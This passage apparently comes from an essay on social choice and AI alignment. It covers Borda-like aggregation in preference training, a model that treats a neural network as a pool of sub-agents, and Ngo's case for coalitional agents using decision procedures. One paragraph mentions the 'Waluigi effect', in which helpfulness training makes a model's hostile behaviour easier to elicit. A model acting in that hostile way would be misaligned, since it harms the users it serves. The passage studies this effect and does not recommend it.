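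For example, merging a list on one topic with a list on another can produce a balance that no single prompt would. Voting to select one copy's list cannot produce such a balance, though it may make a good list more likely. The theorem concerns which outputs a designer can obtain, so it does not determine how to choose between F and G, both of which each adviser can already recommend.

### A neural network as a group of agents

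So far, each AI system has counted as one member of a panel, but a single model's objective may already combine many people's values. Developers often train a language model with a score learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that under ideal conditions, the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is a version of the Borda count, an old voting rule.

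Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats a random alternative 60% of the time and B beats one 70% of the time, so B gets the higher score although most people prefer A to B. The method favours answers that few people dislike. The result also depends on which alternatives are on the list, so adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the result.

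In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat a single neural network as a group of sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so more probable outcomes have higher utility. The network's own distribution is a logarithmic pool of the sub-agents' distributions.

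A sub-agent i gains from joining the pool P if

the average of log Pᵢ under P is greater than the average of log Pᵢ under Pᵢ.

With only two outcomes, two different sub-agents can never both gain. The pool's probabilities always lie between theirs, and a sub-agent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the sub-agent does. If they share a favourite, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if their favourites differ, both lose. For example, if Dick gives E a probability of 0.1 and Jane gives it 0.3, the pool gives it about 0.179. Both favour "not E", to which the pool gives 0.821. On this measure Jane gains, because she gave it 0.7, but Dick loses, because he gave it 0.9.

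With three outcomes, both can gain.

| Distribution | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Welfare of sub-agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | – |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |

By symmetry, sub-agent 2 has the same results. Both gain from the logarithmic pool because it moves probability towards the outcome they both favour.

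Under a linear pool, it is impossible for some members to gain without any losing. If two sub-agents exchanged distributions, the total change in their welfare would be minus the sum, over all outcomes, of

(P₁ − P₂) × (log P₁ − log P₂).

The two brackets always have the same sign, so the total falls unless the distributions are identical. A linear pool has the same effect as letting a randomly chosen member act for everyone. The weighted total of the members' gains is a sum of such exchanges, so it is negative and at least one member loses.

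This test of gain is very different from the weak Pareto condition, under which Dick compares two acts using his own probabilities. Lee and colleagues calculate a member's welfare using the pool's distribution, so the pool can pass the test by assigning a higher probability to an outcome the member favours. That makes sense if the distribution describes what the network will do, but if it is a forecast of something outside the network's control, the gain only reflects greater optimism in the forecast.

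The two conditions can favour different pools. In the example, both sub-agents give the first outcome a probability of 0.90, so both would prefer a lottery with a 0.91 chance of a prize to a bet on that outcome. The logarithmic pool ranks the bet higher, which violates the weak Pareto condition, although both sub-agents gain from this pool on the other test. The linear pool ranks the lottery higher, as the sub-agents do, but both lose from it on that test.

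Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of sub-agents, no weights let every sub-agent gain. A sub-agent that gains may itself consist of smaller sub-agents that lose. They apply their model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make hostile behaviour easier to elicit. If the network's overall behaviour must stay nearly the same, extra weight on a helpful sub-agent has to be offset elsewhere, for example by more weight on an opposing one. That condition may not hold when training is meant to change the behaviour.

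It is also unclear whether real networks contain such sub-agents. One of the paper's theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different sub-agents, so the existence of a split is no evidence about how a network works. The sub-agents need not correspond to identifiable parts of a trained model, according to the paper.

### One larger maximiser or a decision procedure

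Richard Ngo, one of the three authors, argued in 2025 that a coalition of expected-utility maximisers should not usually become a single larger maximiser, even if its members have the same beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to its amount. A machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has more weight. With equal weights it is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them.

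A machine that maximises expected utility can't value fairness itself. Alice and Bob might prefer tossing a coin to giving either of them everything, but the machine would never rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. The loser of a toss would also have a reason to back out, and both Alice and Bob would have a reason to misreport their utilities when agreeing on the weights.

Ngo therefore suggests that the members agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest. In the simplest example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Members could also vote, or each take charge of one type of decision. A procedure can deal with choices nobody foresaw, whereas bargaining over every possible outcome in advance is impractical. For more complex groups, which he calls coalitional agents, he proposes prediction markets to combine forecasts, auctions to choose plans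 and votes to settle values. The market prices would serve as the group's beliefs and the vote results as its goals. He presents this as a sketch, and it is still a conjecture that bargaining would lead to such a system.

The argument for a single maximiser is that the members should not settle for an arrangement if another would be better for both. As with Critch's two principals, this means maximising some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Both members can gain from this even if their utilities are proportional to the amount of cake they get. Suppose a fixed budget buys three cakes for one member or one cake for the other, and each member is equally likely to be the cheaper one to serve. If they split the budget, each expects (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1 cake. A machine that weights them equally spends the whole budget on whoever is cheaper to serve, so each expects 1.5 cakes.

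Ngo replies that this gives each member a reason to mislead the other during bargaining about how hard they are to satisfy, and gives the loser a reason to leave. These are serious problems if the members can lie or withdraw, but procedures have them too. Someone who cuts a cake and knows the other's tastes can divide it to her own advantage, and voters can often gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Which arrangement is better seems to depend on how well the members can check each other's reports and enforce the agreement.

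The efficiency argument also supports a single Bayesian maximiser only if the members have the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the efficient machine is the one Critch described, which shifts weight towards the members who predict better.
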